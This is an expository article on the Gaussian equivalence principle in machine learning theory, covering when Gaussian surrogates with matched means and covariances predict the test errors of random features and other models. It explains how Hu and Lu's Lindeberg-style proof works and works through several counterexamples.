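# The Gaussian equivalence principle: can means and covariances predict and explain how neural networks generalise?

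## Background: test error, high dimensions and the statistics of data

The Gaussian equivalence principle is a claim in the mathematical theory of machine learning about models with very many inputs and parameters. According to the principle, such a model's errors stay the same if we replace the real data with random data from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that has the same means and covariances. Where this is true, a theorist can use these two summaries of the data to calculate how well the model will do on new inputs. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the principle as a common modelling assumption and present simple models for which it gives wrong answers.

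A neural network often has more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit those examples exactly, including their noise, yet it frequently does well on inputs it was not trained on. This ability is called generalisation. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, find little consensus about its cause and argue that any explanation has to take account of how real data are structured. The Gaussian equivalence principle bears on how much of that structure an explanation needs. If the principle held everywhere, means and covariances would be enough to predict a network's errors on new inputs.

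### Learning from examples

In a supervised task, a learner has n training examples, each consisting of an input x and a label y. The input is a list of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and the label is a number or a class. The pairs are independent samples from one unknown distribution. The learner adjusts the parameters θ of a function f(x; θ) that predicts y from x. A loss ℓ measures the error of each prediction, for instance as the squared difference between y and f(x; θ).

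The training error is the average loss over the n examples. The test error is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution,

R(θ) = E[ℓ(y, f(x; θ))],

and it is the quantity that measures generalisation. A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples.

Most of the theory concerns one way of choosing θ, regularised empirical risk minimisation. The learner picks the θ that minimises

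(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)) + λ‖θ‖²,

where the first term is the training error and λ sets a price on large parameters. With squared loss and a function f that is linear in θ, this is ridge regression, and the minimiser has an explicit formula. For other convex losses there is usually no formula, but with λ above zero and f still linear in θ there is exactly one minimiser, so the test error of "the" trained model is well defined.

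### Why errors become predictable in high dimension

Classical statistics keeps the dimension d fixed while the number of samples n grows, so that estimates converge to the true values. This regime seldom describes modern models, so theorists use the proportional limit, in which the number of samples, the input dimension and the number of model features all go to infinity at fixed ratios.

When the number of samples n and the dimension d grow in proportion, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix do not converge to those of the true one. For example, if the d input coordinates are independent with variance one, every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix equals 1. With four samples per dimension, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread between 0.25 and 2.25, and this spread does not vanish as n and d grow.

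Test errors nevertheless settle, and Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, explain this by contrasting vectors with scalars. A random vector with d independent coordinates of variance one lies far from its mean, at a squared distance of about d, and two independent draws are separated by a squared distance of about 2d. But the average of the vector's coordinates stays within roughly 1/√d of its expected value, because independent fluctuations cancel. A test error is a scalar that combines many small contributions in much the same way. Two people who draw separate large training sets will therefore get different parameters but almost the same test error.

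Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give a precise version for ridge regression with a linear relation between inputs and labels. They split the test error, beyond the unavoidable noise, into a bias, which arises because the true relation isn't fully recovered, and a variance, which arises from noise in the training labels. In the proportional regime, once n is large enough, the bias and variance are each close to a deterministic formula with overwhelming probability. The relative error is at most n^(−0.49) for the bias and n^(−0.99) for the variance, or about 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent at n = 10,000. The formulas depend only on the true coefficients, the noise level, λ, n and the covariance matrix of the inputs.

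In the simplest case one can write the whole learning curve on a line. Let the labels be y = β·x plus noise of variance σ², let the coordinates of x be independent with variance one, and let λ shrink to zero. Write r = n/d for the number of samples per dimension. Then Liao and Mahoney obtain, for the test error beyond the noise,

(1 − r)‖β‖² + σ² r/(1 − r) when r < 1, and σ²/(r − 1) when r > 1.

With ‖β‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 at half a sample per dimension (r = 0.5) and 1.0 at r = 0.9, and it grows without bound as r approaches 1. It then falls to 1.0 at r = 1.1 and 0.1 at r = 2. Over part of this range, more data make the model worse. This is called double descent, and a larger λ largely removes it. The classical formula, σ²/r, has no peak, and at r = 2 it gives 0.05, half the correct value.

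### Means, covariances and what they leave out

The mean of a variable is its average value. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated. Means and covariances are the first two in a sequence of quantities called cumulants. The higher-order cumulants, from the third onward, capture correlations among three or more variables (Bardone and Goldt, 2024, *Sliding Down the Stairs*). For a single variable, the third cumulant measures skew and the fourth measures the weight of the tails. All higher-order cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, and its means and covariances determine it completely.

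Two variables can have zero covariance and still be dependent. Let x be Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and let z = x² − 1. Then z also has mean zero, and the covariance of x and z is E[x³] − E[x] = 0, although x determines z exactly. The dependence appears in the third-order average E[x²z] = E[x⁴] − E[x²] = 3 − 1 = 2. For a Gaussian pair with the same means and covariances, this average would be zero and the two variables would be independent. About 24 per cent of the draws of the second variable would also fall below −1, the minimum value of z. A learner could therefore predict z perfectly from x on the original data, but x would be no help in predicting the second variable of the Gaussian pair.

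### Teachers, students and random features

Calculating a test error requires knowing how the labels are generated. A common approach is the teacher-student setup, which statistical physicists developed from the late 1980s. A fixed function, the teacher, generates the labels, and a model, the student, learns to imitate it from examples. In the traditional version, the coordinates of the inputs are drawn independently from a simple distribution.

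The setup is tractable because both functions usually depend on the input only through a few weighted sums. Suppose the student computes u = w·x and the teacher v = w*·x, and each outputs the sign of its sum. If u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, the student and teacher disagree with probability arccos(ρ)/π, or about 14 per cent at ρ = 0.9. An average over thousands of input coordinates therefore depends only on ρ. In general, the averages of u², uv and v² play this role, and *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) uses the physicists' term "order parameters" for them.

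The student that appears most often in this literature is the random features model, a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. Its p hidden units compute

φⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ·x), j = 1, …, p,

where the weight vectors wⱼ are random and never change, and σ is a nonlinear activation function. Training adjusts only the final weighted sum of these features. The model is therefore nonlinear in x but linear in its trainable parameters, so the machinery of ridge regression applies. It omits feature learning, in which the first layer adapts to the task.

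When p goes to infinity with the data fixed, the random features model becomes kernel regression. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ in the hidden layer is the average of σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′) over the units. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to a fixed function K(x, x′), called the kernel. The prediction at a new input becomes a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs, and no longer depends on the particular random weights drawn. Misiakiewicz and Montanari connect such models to ordinary networks. If a network's weights hardly move during training, it behaves like its first-order expansion around the initial weights, which is also linear in the parameters.

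### Splitting an activation function

The nonlinearity σ is the remaining obstacle to calculation, and Hermite polynomials are the standard way round it. In normalised form the first three are

He₀(t) = 1, He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2.

When t is a standard Gaussian variable, the normalised Hermite polynomials Heₖ(t) each have mean square one, and the average product of any two different ones is zero. One can therefore split σ into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and find each coefficient separately by averaging σ(t)·Heₖ(t).

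For the S-shaped function tanh, Liao and Mahoney give a constant of zero and a linear coefficient of 0.606, so that

tanh(t) = 0.606 t + remainder.

The coefficient is smaller than the slope of tanh at the origin, which is 1, because a standard Gaussian variable often takes values where the curve flattens. The mean square of tanh(t) is 0.394, of which the linear part accounts for 0.367 and the remainder for 0.027. Since tanh is an odd function, its quadratic coefficient is zero. The rectified linear unit, max(0, t), is not odd, and it equals 0.40 + 0.50 t + 0.28 He₂(t) plus a small remainder.

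In both cases the remainder is a function of t but uncorrelated with it, as x² − 1 was with x. Someone who looked only at covariances would take it for independent noise.

### When a weighted sum is Gaussian

A linear model's prediction depends on the input only through a single score, the weighted sum θ·x (or θ·φ(x) for a model with features). In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on the fact that many measures of performance are functions of this score's distribution. The score can look Gaussian even when the inputs are not Gaussian.

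The reason is the central limit theorem. The distribution of a sum of many independent terms approaches a Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the individual terms, as long as each contributes only a tiny share of the variance. For example, the sum of ten thousand equally weighted coin flips is approximately Gaussian, though each flip has only two outcomes. Extended versions of the theorem allow weak dependence between the terms.

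The theorem fails when a few terms dominate the sum. If one coin flip accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, the sum's distribution has two peaks, however many small terms make up the rest.

It also fails when the terms share a common factor. Suppose each pixel of an image is an independent standard Gaussian number times a contrast c shared by the whole image, and c² is 0.5 for half of the images and 1.5 for the rest. The pixels are uncorrelated and have variance one, but any weighted sum of them is c times a Gaussian, so its distribution is a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one. Scaled to variance one, the sum has a fourth moment of 3.75 for any number of pixels, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. For weights drawn at random, Goldt and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the length of the input vary little from one example to the next and that its covariance not be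 concentrated in a few directions.

Training, however, fits the weights to the data rather than drawing them at random. Yaakoubi and colleagues point to several settings in which the fitted weights line up with some special structure in the inputs. The score can then stay non-Gaussian no matter how high the dimension.

### The appeal of Gaussian data, and the objection to it

Theorists like Gaussian inputs because exact answers exist for them. A fixed weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is exactly Gaussian, so no limit theorem is needed, and several methods give the asymptotic training and test errors. Yaakoubi and colleagues list random matrix theory, an iterative method called approximate message passing, and a comparison theorem for Gaussian optimisation problems, and note that all of them lead to essentially the same system of equations. Classical learning theory instead allows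 the data to have any distribution and only bounds the error in the worst case. Batterman and Woodward observe that these bounds are typically too loose to be informative for models as flexible as neural networks.

But images do not look like draws from a Gaussian. Batterman and Woodward revisit photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. The strength of the brightness fluctuations in these pictures falls off as a power of their spatial frequency, so the statistics look alike at every scale. A Gaussian model can reproduce that law because it concerns covariances. It cannot reproduce the objects, which appear as regions of slowly changing brightness broken by sudden edges and show up in correlations among three or more pixels. Text seems even further from Gaussian because it is a sequence of discrete symbols. There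 is also evidence that networks use what a Gaussian omits. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Bardone and Goldt cite a drop in test accuracy of up to 65 per cent when the training images lack their higher-order cumulants.

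## What the principle claims, and what it does not

The principle is a claim about the errors of a trained model, so the fact that photographs don't look Gaussian is not by itself evidence against it. Judging the claim requires knowing which variables the theorist replaces with Gaussian ones and which numbers should then match. Papers that use the name differ on both.

### The exact statement

Wen and colleagues state the principle for models that are linear in a set of p features φ(x). The features may be the raw pixels, the hidden units of a random features model or the last hidden layer of a trained network. The label depends on the input through a latent signal s(x), a short list of numbers whose length stays fixed while the dimension grows:

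y = η(s(x), ε),

where η is a fixed link function and ε is independent noise. For a teacher that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, the signal is the sum w*·x and the link function is the sign.

The Gaussian surrogate replaces the combined list (s(x), φ(x)) with a Gaussian vector that has the same means and covariances. Its labels come from applying the same link function to the Gaussian version of the signal. A learner with a fixed loss and penalty λ trains separately on n real examples and on n surrogate examples. According to the principle, as n, p and d go to infinity together, the difference between the two training errors tends to zero in probability, and so does the difference between the two test errors.

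Each model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on, real for one and Gaussian for the other. The principle therefore does not imply that a classifier trained on Gaussian noise would recognise photographs. It also does not imply that the two models have similar parameters, or predict which photographs the model trained on real data gets wrong.

In the surrogate, the labels and features are related only through the covariances between signal and features, because jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Wen and colleagues point out that the same labels can arise from different pairs of signal and link function. The choice of pair can therefore change the surrogate, although it has no effect on the real data.

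Suppose the input is standard Gaussian, the features are all the products xᵢxⱼ (squares included) minus their means, and the label is (u·x)² − 1 for some direction u of length one. If the signal is u·x and the link function does the squaring, the covariance of the signal with any feature is a third-order average of Gaussian variables, which is zero, so the surrogate's features are useless for predicting its labels. If the signal is instead the label itself, it is an exact weighted sum of the features in both the real data and the surrogate, so a linear fit can be perfect. A linear fit to enough real examples is perfect, which matches the second surrogate but not the first. A statement of the principle must therefore specify the signal, and Wen and colleagues do this with a standard form built from Hermite polynomials.

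For random features with standard Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length one, the surrogate takes a simple form. In the proportional limit, the hidden unit σ(wⱼ·x) becomes

μ₀ + μ₁ wⱼ·x + μ₂ zⱼ,

where the zⱼ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The constant μ₀ is the average of σ, μ₁ is its linear Hermite coefficient, and μ₂² is the mean square of the remainder. For tanh the three constants are 0, 0.606 and about 0.17. The remainder, which is really a function of wⱼ·x, turns into pure noise. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, use the name "Gaussian equivalence conjecture" for the claim that this exchange leaves both errors unchanged in the limit, and they prove it for a class of smooth losses and activation functions. In their simulations with 200 input dimensions and 600 samples, the errors of the two models were already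 very close.

### Where the idea came from

Probabilists have known since the 1970s and 1980s that, under mild conditions, most low-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional distribution are approximately Gaussian. The Gaussian surrogate for a learning problem came later, from random matrix theory. Several groups had found that a nonlinearity changes the limiting spectrum of a large random matrix only through constants like the three above. In 2019 Song Mei and Andrea Montanari used an equivalent Gaussian model to analyse ridge regression with random features, and Montanari and other colleagues soon applied one to maximum-margin classifiers.

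Some papers still use the name for the matrix result. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the Gaussian equivalence principle as the claim that certain nonlinear random matrices have the same limiting spectrum and resolvent traces (averages that encode the spectrum) as linear ones with the same first two moments. Results of this kind are enough to obtain the errors for ridge regression, but Hu and Lu explain that they are not enough for other losses, because the errors are then no longer simple functions of the matrix's singular values and vectors.

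Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, arrived at a similar Gaussian model from a question about data. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but estimates place the whole collection near a surface of only about 14 dimensions. For CIFAR-10 the figures are 3,072 inputs and about 35 dimensions. In their "hidden manifold model", a list c of D independent Gaussian numbers gives a position on such a surface. A fixed matrix F and a nonlinear function f turn it into an input with N coordinates,

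x = f(cF/√D),

while the teacher computes the label directly from c. These inputs are correlated and not Gaussian. Yet the weighted sums that the student and teacher compute become jointly Gaussian as D and N grow in proportion, provided that the student's weights do not line up too closely with the rows of F. Goldt and colleagues named this the Gaussian equivalence property. One consequence is that f influences the learning curve only through three averages, so two quite different functions that share them give the same curve. The earlier random-matrix analyses had needed F to be random, whereas here it can be any matrix that meets the alignment condition, including one learnt from data.

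### From weighted sums to trained networks

A year later, Goldt and colleagues gave the property a general definition that covers data from a deep generative network. A student with K hidden units computes K weighted sums of its input (or of fixed features of it), and a teacher with M hidden units computes M weighted sums of the latent numbers c. K and M stay fixed while the other dimensions grow. For given student weights, these K + M sums have a joint distribution over random examples. The Gaussian equivalence property holds if the distance between this distribution and the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance goes to zero. The mean squared test error then becomes an integral over K + M Gaussian variables, which one can evaluate from the order parameters and the output weights.

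When the student's weights are random and independent of the data, the property follows from the older results on projections. The "Deep Gaussian Equivalence Conjecture" of 2020 extends it to trained weights. It assumes that the teacher's weights are independent random numbers and that the covariance of the student's inputs or features "satisfies some weak correlation property". The student learns either by one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for a single small update, or by minimising a convex loss with a ridge penalty over fixed features. The conjecture is that the property holds in probability for the trained weights as the number of examples and the dimensions grow in proportion.

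Goldt and colleagues call this surprising, since training makes the weights depend on the data. The difficulty is milder in one-pass learning, where each new example is independent of the current weights and the property can be applied again at each step, whereas in full-batch training the same examples shape the weights throughout. The conjecture is also somewhat open-ended because of how its correlation condition is worded, and its proposers' 2020 proof covers generators with a single layer. Even where the property holds, it only gives the test error once the order parameters are known. Finding the order parameters that training produces requires further equations.

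Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, state the principle more broadly: an "appropriately chosen Gaussian model" should exactly capture "the test error of a neural network trained on realistic inputs" in the limit. The network may change all its layers, and the inputs may be real photographs. The wording does not specify which Gaussian model is appropriate, so if one gives the wrong error, a defender of the principle can propose another. They introduce this version to show that even a single trained neuron can violate it. The theorems for fixed features do not establish the broad version, so such a violation does not contradict them.

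### Claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of Gaussian equivalence tend to run together four claims:

- The inputs are Gaussian.
- A few weighted sums of the inputs are jointly Gaussian.
- The features, taken together, behave like Gaussian variables with the same means and covariances.
- The training and test errors equal those of the Gaussian surrogate.

The principle is the last of these. It does not require Gaussian inputs, as the hidden manifold model shows. Wen and colleagues also find that it can fail when the inputs are exactly Gaussian, because nonlinear features of Gaussian inputs need not behave like Gaussian variables.

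Whether weighted sums of real inputs are Gaussian depends on the dataset and the weights. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) plotted images along the directions in which they vary most. The first few coordinates were fairly close to Gaussian for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN (photographed house numbers), and least so for MNIST (handwritten digits).

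Yaakoubi and colleagues object that the literature uses "universality" in several inequivalent ways, and they introduce separate terms. "Performance universality" means that the errors agree with those of the surrogate. It can hold without "score universality", which means that the trained model's score on a new input is Gaussian. "Minimizer universality" means that the trained weights, which vary randomly with the training set, are asymptotically Gaussian.

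The means and covariances of the features also carry different information from those of the inputs. To predict the test error of kernel regression, Karkada and colleagues treat the kernel's features as Gaussian, which is the usual universality assumption. To work out the covariance of those features, they also treat the raw images as Gaussian. In an appendix, they call this second assumption stronger and more naive, and find it all the more surprising that it often works.

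Quadratic features show why it is stronger. The covariance of the features x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ is

E[x₁x₂x₃x₄] − E[x₁x₂]E[x₃x₄],

and its first term is a fourth-order average of the pixels. A theorist who measures feature covariances on real images therefore uses some higher-order information about those images. One who models the pixels as Gaussian computes the same quantity from pixel means and covariances alone. A successful prediction of the first kind is weaker evidence that two moments of the data are enough.

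Very wide networks also have a well-known Gaussian limit, but there the randomness comes from the weights. If the weights of an untrained network are drawn at random many times, the distribution of its output at a fixed input approaches a Gaussian as the hidden layer grows, and its outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian. In the Gaussian equivalence property, the weights are fixed and the randomness comes from the inputs. When one trained network processes many images, for example, its weighted sums form a bell curve. Goldt and colleagues note that the wide-network argument requires random weights that are independent of everything else, so it does not extend to data from a trained generator.

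### What squared loss gives for free

Part of the principle is true of any data in any dimension. Take a linear predictor θ·x with fixed weights and expand its mean squared error:

E[(y − θ·x)²] = E[y²] − 2 Σᵢ θᵢ E[y xᵢ] + Σᵢⱼ θᵢθⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ].

Every term is a weight times an average of a product of two variables. A Gaussian vector with the same means and covariances as (x, y) gives the same averages, and therefore the same error. This does not depend on a central limit theorem, and it also holds with features φ(x) in place of x. The same weights minimise the error for both distributions, so with unlimited data and squared loss a linear model would always reach the same error as its Gaussian surrogate.

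The derivation breaks down once the weights come from a finite training set, because they then depend on the data in a complicated way. A model with a single input is enough to show this. Let x have mean zero and variance one, let y = βx plus independent noise of variance σ², and estimate β by least squares from n examples. The test error beyond the noise, averaged over training sets, is

σ² E[1/(x₁² + … + xₙ²)],

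where x₁, …, xₙ are now the inputs of the n examples. If x is a coin flip with values +1 and −1, the sum is always n and the error is σ²/n. If x is Gaussian, the error is σ²/(n − 2) for n above 2. With ten examples that makes 0.1σ² against 0.125σ², even though the two inputs have the same mean and variance.

As n grows, the gap closes simply because both estimates converge to β. The gap also closes in the proportional limit, but there the estimated weights do not converge to the true ones, so the theorems are needed to prove it.

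Other losses depend on more than second moments even when the weights are fixed. A prediction error that is always +1 or −1 has the same mean square as a zero-mean Gaussian error of variance one, but their mean absolute values are 1 and about 0.80. Misclassification rates also depend on the whole distribution of the score.

Yaakoubi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear teacher, 50 training samples and inputs of 30 independent coordinates, each with a two-peaked distribution. With squared loss, the Gaussian surrogate predicted the test error correctly, although the scores were not Gaussian. When they mixed some absolute error into the training loss, the prediction failed. Their analysis implies that, with a linear teacher, the limiting error of ridge regression depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance, but it rests on a comparison principle that they conjecture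 and do not prove. Wen and colleagues call a Gaussian score a necessary condition for equivalence, which is compatible with the squared-loss result only if it is read as a condition for losses in general. Squared loss is therefore the least demanding test of the principle.

### One Gaussian for all the data, or one for each class

For classification, the surrogate can be a single Gaussian fitted to all the data, or a Gaussian mixture model in which each class has its own mean and covariance. Both match "means and covariances", but only the mixture retains those of each class. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt use a mixture of ten Gaussians for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

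A Gaussian surrogate can differ greatly from the original data even when their means and covariances match. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product, y = x₁x₂. All three variables have mean zero. The covariance of the inputs is E[x₁x₂] = 0. The covariance of the first input with the label is E[x₁y] = E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for the second input. In a jointly Gaussian surrogate with these moments, the three variables are independent, so the inputs carry no information about the label, even though they determine it in the original data.

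We now fit a separate Gaussian to each class. When y = +1, the two signs are equal, so the inputs are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is +1. When y = −1, the signs differ and the covariance is −1. The Gaussian for the first class lies on the line x₂ = x₁ and the Gaussian for the second on the line x₂ = −x₁. A classifier that checks the sign of x₁x₂ makes no errors on either the original data or the mixture of the two Gaussians.

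The class covariances succeed here because they capture a third-order statistic of the inputs and label together. The average of x₁x₂ within a class depends on the label as well as the two inputs, and corresponds to the third-order average E[x₁x₂y] = 1 in the full data. Pooling the classes cancels the two covariances and loses this information. A mixture of Gaussians is also not Gaussian. In the mixture just described, E[x₁²x₂²] is 3, compared with 1 for the single Gaussian. So even if one Gaussian fails on a dataset, a mixture might do better.

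How well a learner does also depends on which features it can use. A linear classifier that takes the sign of θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ gets half of the cases wrong on the mixture for almost any choice of weights, because the sum is symmetric around zero in both classes. A quadratic feature model would have no difficulty, because x₁x₂ is one of its features and has covariance 1 with the label. But class covariances can't always distinguish the classes, because they are identical in both when the label is the product of three random signs.

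## Why a Gaussian can stand in for non-Gaussian data

Hu and Lu's proof for random features shows how non-Gaussian and Gaussian features can lead to the same errors. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a Gaussian input, so its output is not Gaussian. The proof combines two facts to get around this, namely that in high dimension the nonlinear parts of different units are almost unrelated and no single training example has much influence on the fitted weights.

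### What the surrogate keeps of each hidden unit

The frozen weight vectors f₁, …, f_p form the columns of a matrix F, so an input g produces the features

a = σ(Fᵀg),

where σ acts on each coordinate separately. In this notation, the surrogate features are

b = μ₀ + μ₁Fᵀg + μ₂z,

with fresh noise z for each example. Both models use the same input g and the same label. With t a standard Gaussian variable, the constants are

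μ₀ = E[σ(t)], μ₁ = E[tσ(t)], μ₂ = √(E[σ(t)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²).

For the rectified linear unit, μ₀ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Both E[tσ(t)] and E[σ(t)²] equal E[max(t, 0)²], which is 0.5. So μ₁ is 0.5, and μ₂ is √(0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25), or about 0.301.

Theorists often use the S-shaped function erf(t/√2) because it gives many of the integrals they need exact formulas. It maps a standard Gaussian variable to one distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, so its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1/3. Its linear coefficient μ₁ is 1/√π, or about 0.564, so μ₂ = √(1/3 − 1/π), or about 0.123.

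The constant μ₀ is an offset that every example shares, μ₁ is how strongly a unit passes on the linear signal fⱼ·g, and μ₂ is the size of the noise that replaces the rest of the unit's output. This noise makes up about 27 per cent of a unit's variance with a rectified linear activation and 4.5 per cent with erf.

To see why noise is a fair replacement, take two hidden units whose weight vectors have length one and inner product r. The average product of Heₖ(f₁·g) and Heₖ(f₂·g) is rᵏ, so the covariance of the two units is

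μ₁²r + c₂²r² + c₃²r³ + …,

where c₂, c₃ and so on are the higher Hermite coefficients of σ. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d, which is 0.07 for d = 200. With erf, whose quadratic coefficient is zero, the linear parts then contribute about 0.0225 to the covariance and the remainders at most 0.000005. There are about p² pairs of units, so even tiny covariances could add up. Hu and Lu rule this out for odd activation functions by showing that the covariance matrices of a and b differ, in spectral norm, by no more than about 1/√p, up to powers of log p.

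The theorem implies a limit on what the model can learn. Suppose the teacher computes s = ξ·g for some unit vector ξ and outputs s³ − 3s, which has zero covariance with s. The surrogate features then have zero covariance with the label, so ridge regression on them learns nothing useful. By the theorem, the same is true of real tanh features in the proportional limit, even though tanh has a cubic part. The cubic part is spread so thinly over the units that it can't be recovered from a number of samples proportional to d.

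### Random weights and trained weights

The trained weights θ give each example the score θ·a/√p, where 1/√p keeps the score of order one. If the weights are drawn independently of the data, the score is nearly Gaussian by older projection theorems, which Goldt and colleagues trace to Sudakov (1978) and Diaconis and Freedman (1984).

A short argument explains these results. If we fix one data vector x and draw the weights θ as independent standard Gaussian numbers, the score θ·x/√p is exactly Gaussian, with variance ‖x‖²/p. If almost all data vectors have about the same length, their scores have about the same variance, so the score is nearly Gaussian when both the weights and the data vary. If two independent data vectors are also nearly orthogonal, their scores are nearly independent. A histogram of scores over many data vectors then looks much the same, and therefore close to Gaussian,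 for almost every draw of θ.

"Almost every" allows exceptions, and training can lead to them. Suppose x has 10,000 independent coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is the first coordinate. Projecting x onto nearly every direction gives a bell curve, but the best predictor puts all its weight on the first coordinate, so its score takes only two values. A proof for trained weights has to show that training does not lead to such a direction.

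### The proof for random features

Hu and Lu study the minimum over θ of

Σₜ ℓ(θ·aₜ/√p; yₜ) + Σⱼ h(θⱼ),

where h is a penalty such as λθⱼ². Write Φ(A) for this minimum with the real features and Φ(B) for the minimum with the surrogate features. Dividing by p gives their definition of the training error, which includes the penalty.

They start by excluding unusual first layers. The weight vectors must have length close to one and be nearly orthogonal to one another and to the teacher's direction ξ, with inner products of order 1/√p up to powers of log p. The largest singular value of F must also stay bounded. A random Gaussian F meets these conditions with probability close to one. They then hold F fixed, so only the examples are random.

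The main technique comes from Jarl Lindeberg's 1922 proof of the central limit theorem. It replaces the n real feature vectors with their surrogates, one at a time, until the whole training set is Gaussian. If Φₖ is the minimum after k swaps, then Φ₀ = Φ(A) and Φₙ = Φ(B).

Adding or removing one example changes the minimum by an amount of order one, and so changes the training error by about 1/p. This estimate alone is too weak, because n is proportional to p and n changes of this size could add up to a difference that doesn't shrink as p grows. The rest of the argument shows that the average effects of the real and surrogate versions of an example on the training error differ by only about p^(−3/2).

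**Leaving one example out.** To compare Φₖ₋₁ with Φₖ, remove example k and refit the model to the others. Let s be the score that these leave-one-out weights give to the missing example, in its real or its surrogate version. Putting the example back raises the minimum by approximately

min over u of ℓ(u; yₖ) + (s − u)²/(2γ).

Here u is the new prediction for example k. The first term is the loss on that example. The second is the increase in the other examples' total loss plus the penalty when the prediction moves from s to u. γ measures how easily the prediction can move. With the squared loss ½(u − yₖ)² and γ = 1, the best u lies halfway between s and yₖ, and the minimum rises by (s − yₖ)²/4.

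Hu and Lu show that this approximation has a typical error of about 1/√p and that γ is nearly the same for the two versions of the example. Because γ is a quadratic function of the features and averages over many coordinates, it depends almost entirely on their covariance matrix, which is nearly the same for both versions.

The leave-one-out weights were fitted without example k, so they don't depend on it. Given these weights, the score s is a weighted sum of many weakly dependent features. By a central limit theorem, the pair (s, ξ·gₖ) has nearly the same joint distribution for the real features as for the surrogate features, where it is exactly Gaussian. The comparison has to include the teacher's sum ξ·gₖ because the label in the loss depends on it. Since the joint distributions nearly match, the average increase in the minimum is also nearly the same for real and surrogate features.

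For this step Hu and Lu use Stein's method, which relies on the fact that a variable W is standard Gaussian exactly when E[Wψ(W)] = E[ψ′(W)] for every suitable smooth function ψ. A variable that nearly satisfies this identity is therefore nearly Gaussian. The hidden units depend on one another, which complicates the argument. To deal with unit i, Hu and Lu subtract from the input of every other unit the part that correlates with fᵢ·g, so that the remainder is independent of unit i. The subtraction changes each of the other units only slightly because the weight vectors are nearly orthogonal.

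The resulting error bound grows with the size of the largest weight. This makes sense, because if one weight dominated, the score would be mostly the output of a single hidden unit. Much of the technical work goes into showing that the largest fitted weight grows no faster than a power of log p.

This argument requires leaving the example out, because a model's scores on its own training examples are not Gaussian. Hu and Lu plotted such scores for a classifier with 600 input dimensions, 900 tanh features and 1,800 training examples. The histograms differed visibly from a bell curve, and more so as they weakened the penalty. With squared loss, this happens because the fitted prediction is about (s + γyₖ)/(1 + γ), a mixture of a Gaussian score s and the label yₖ, and a label of ±1 is far from Gaussian.

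Each of the n swaps contributes at most about p^(−3/2), so the total difference is at most about 1/√p, again up to powers of log p. The two training errors therefore have the same limit. Because the bound contains unspecified constants, it gives no guarantee for a network of a particular size.

Two problems can have the same minimum value at different weights, so equal training errors do not imply equal test errors. The test error depends on two order parameters: the variance q of the surrogate score on a new example, and its covariance m with the teacher's sum. Hu and Lu find both by adding a small extra term, p(τ₁q + τ₂m), to the objective and seeing how the minimum value changes.

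In one dimension, for example, the minimum of (θ − 2)² + τθ² over θ is 4τ/(1 + τ). Its slope at τ = 0 is 4, the value of θ² at the original solution θ = 2. In the same way, the slopes of the perturbed training error at τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 0 are q and m. The swapping argument still works with the extra term, so the real and surrogate minima agree in the limit for every small τ₁ and τ₂. Their slopes at zero then agree too, provided that the limiting function is differentiable there, which the theorem assumes for the Gaussian model.

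A new test example is independent of the trained weights, so the central limit theorem applies to it directly. The test error is then an average over two Gaussian variables with variances 1 and q and covariance m. If the teacher and student both output signs, the arccosine formula gives their disagreement, with ρ = m/√q.

### Which assumptions matter

Several of the theorem's assumptions only simplify the proof. The activation function must be odd and have three bounded derivatives, which excludes the rectified linear unit. Oddness ensures that the features average to zero. Hu and Lu expect the result to hold without oddness, and they tested this in a simulation with rectified linear units, squared loss and a linear teacher. A second simulation used tanh units, logistic loss and a teacher that outputs a sign. In both, the close agreement at d = 200 and n = 600 held as the number of hidden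 units varied, with results averaged over 100 trials. The errors also matched the theoretical curves for the Gaussian model.

The loss must also be smooth, which excludes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yu) of support vector machines. The result can be extended to the hinge loss by rounding off its corner by an amount that shrinks as p grows, but the rate is then slower. The entries of F need not be exactly Gaussian. Other independent random weight vectors would also work if their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

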